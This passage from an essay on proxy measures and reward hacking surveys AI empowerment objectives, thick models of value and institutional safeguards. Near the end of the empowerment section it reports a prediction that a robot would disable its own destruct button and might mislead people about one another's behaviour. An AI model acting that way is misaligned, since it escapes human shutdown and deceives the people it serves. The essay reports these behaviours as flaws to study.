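The most demanding method is to change the proxy as conditions change. When the city has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, happiness uses 16 units of resources and beauty uses 4. A small amount of extra resources would produce about twice as much beauty as happiness, so the planners should switch their proxy to beauty until the two are level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a version of this method reaches the best possible state under their Compactness condition. But the planners must know how much each feature currently contributes to the true value and keep all the other features constant. Neth points out that planners who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy.

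A system can also use several proxies at once and require good results on all of them. AI researchers do this by training several reward models, so that one model's mistake is less likely to decide the result. Using several proxies doesn't help with mistakes they all share. If none of them measures beauty, for example, beauty can still disappear, and someone has to know that beauty matters to add a measure of it.

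Stopping when things get worse needs the least information. The planners only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling, and residents could often tell them. This resembles early stopping in reinforcement learning, but it relies on people's judgement instead of a formula. It works badly if the planners find out late. In the city that started with 3 units of each, the true value begins to fall once happiness passes 3.58. If nobody notices until happiness has risen by another 0.67, beauty has already reached zero. With AI, the method also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

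Neth's model also shows how much a better measure would be worth. The city's best state is worth 6.64 and maximising happiness gives 4.25, so the planners should be willing to sacrifice up to 2.39 to find out what residents value and maximise that instead. In practice they would have to guess this figure, but even with a guess they can judge whether a survey is worth its price.

### Rewarding people's options

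A system could try to increase what people are able to do instead of guessing what they want. Researchers call this *empowerment* and usually measure it by how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. The assistant should write the next few words of a program when they are easy to predict, because the programmer has little to decide, and stop when they are hard to predict, because the programmer probably has a real choice to make. The researchers trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by a language model, was above a threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent and the next four words have probabilities of 95, 90, 95 and 30 percent, the first three have a combined probability of 81 percent, and all four have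 24 percent. The assistant would learn to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
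| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

An assistant that makes fewer suggestions would look worse by most measures of engagement. But the study was small and covered only competition problems. Predictability is also only a proxy for having nothing important to decide. A beginner may need to practise writing predictable code, and a programmer who habitually leaves out a security check is making a predictable mistake.

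Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in small simulated grids with movable boxes. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one trained to empower the user left the bystander with less influence in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on its abilities. It sometimes pushed a box towards the place the bystander wanted to reach and then stood there. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence more often, in 49 to 96 percent of layouts. When the assistant was rewarded for empowering both people, the bystander gained influence in about half of the layouts where they had been losing it, but the user reached fewer goals.

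Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the range of goals the person could reach. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of reaching each possible goal when the person tries, then

power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + …)

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. This measure would show Natasha's loss when the authorities ordered her to go out for the evening, which a count of who went out would not.

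In a simple test, a robot shared a grid with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop the theory for groups. They give more weight to the people with the least power, and a setting called ξ controls how much more. When ξ is 1, as in the 2025 experiment, and two people have two options each, nothing the robot gives one of them can make up for leaving the other with no choice. But with three people, the same setting would let the robot leave one person with no choice to raise the other two from two options each to eight. Fully protecting everyone in a town of 1,000 would require a ξ of about 10.

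They expect the formula to miss subtle but important aspects of power, so their robot favours higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. They also considered having the robot pursue a different goal while keeping power at or above a minimum, but warn that this might be impossible.

The formula leaves out how much each option matters. A choice among sixteen paint colours counts as 4 bits, while the choice between keeping and leaving a job counts as 1.

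The objective can also undermine the agency it is meant to protect. Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help, but would usually leave a pause button working. The robot might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the approach with real people, and call for independent attempts to find its flaws.

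### Thick models of value

A count of options doesn't show why people want them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference scores have the same fault. If someone puts a career before relationships, a list of preferences looks the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. Many AI companies now describe values in written instructions instead, but the paper argues that plain text is too loose, because it doesn't distinguish a value from a slogan or show how to apply the value in a new situation.

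They propose *thick models of value*, structured accounts of what people care about and why. Such a model should do three things:

- distinguish lasting values from habits, fads and addictions
- represent shared norms and goals as well as individual wishes
- carry the reasons behind a value into situations that nobody has discussed yet

For example, an assistant asked about health might work out that the person wants energy and joy more than the longest possible life.

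The method proposed by Edelman and colleagues needs much richer information than clicks or ratings, and someone has to decide what counts as a value. They criticise economists who "correct" preferences for addiction or poor information, because those corrections depend on outside judgements about what is good for people. Their own method also depends on such judgements, but makes them explicit so that people can dispute them. They compare its structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. They describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. An organisation could record people's reasons carefully and still reward its staff by a single number.

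### Safeguards that don't depend on a better number

*Independent audit* can find harm that the target doesn't cover, provided that auditors look beyond the target. If a practice harms one patient in a hundred, an auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen files has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor must be able to recognise the harm but doesn't need a measure of it in advance. Such an audit might have exposed the follow-up appointments that an English eye hospital cancelled to meet its target for new patients. It would not reveal a loss that leaves no trace in the files, such as a question that an employee was too frightened to ask.

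*Channels for complaint* reveal some of those losses, because the person affected can describe something that nobody thought to record. The complaint has to go to someone whose own results it doesn't threaten. In Ryazan, a whistleblower accused local officials, who were then able to organise the response. People also can't complain about harm they don't recognise, such as a false belief that a chatbot has confirmed.

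*Competing evaluators* are useful when they use different methods and don't depend on the organisation they judge. If a company can choose which evaluator's report to publish, it will tend to publish the most favourable one, much as Meta could pick the best of 27 results on a public leaderboard.

Some governments have begun to write parts of this into their rules. *Statement 12* of an Australian government standard for AI requires agencies to choose several complementary measures for each system and look for missing information. It also advises them to reconsider those measures over time and suggests interviewing and observing the system's users. These steps could help an agency discover a loss, but someone must then be able to act on it.

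To avoid pushing a measure too far, a system needs someone who can suspend the target and whose career does not depend on it. China's leaders could have suspended the grain quotas in 1959, but they had committed themselves to the Great Leap Forward. An expiry date would make suspension easier, because people who wanted to keep a target would have to argue for renewing it. However, good targets could lapse too. Many hospital managers would probably have been glad to see the waiting-time targets expire, even though the four-hour limit in emergency departments was saving lives.
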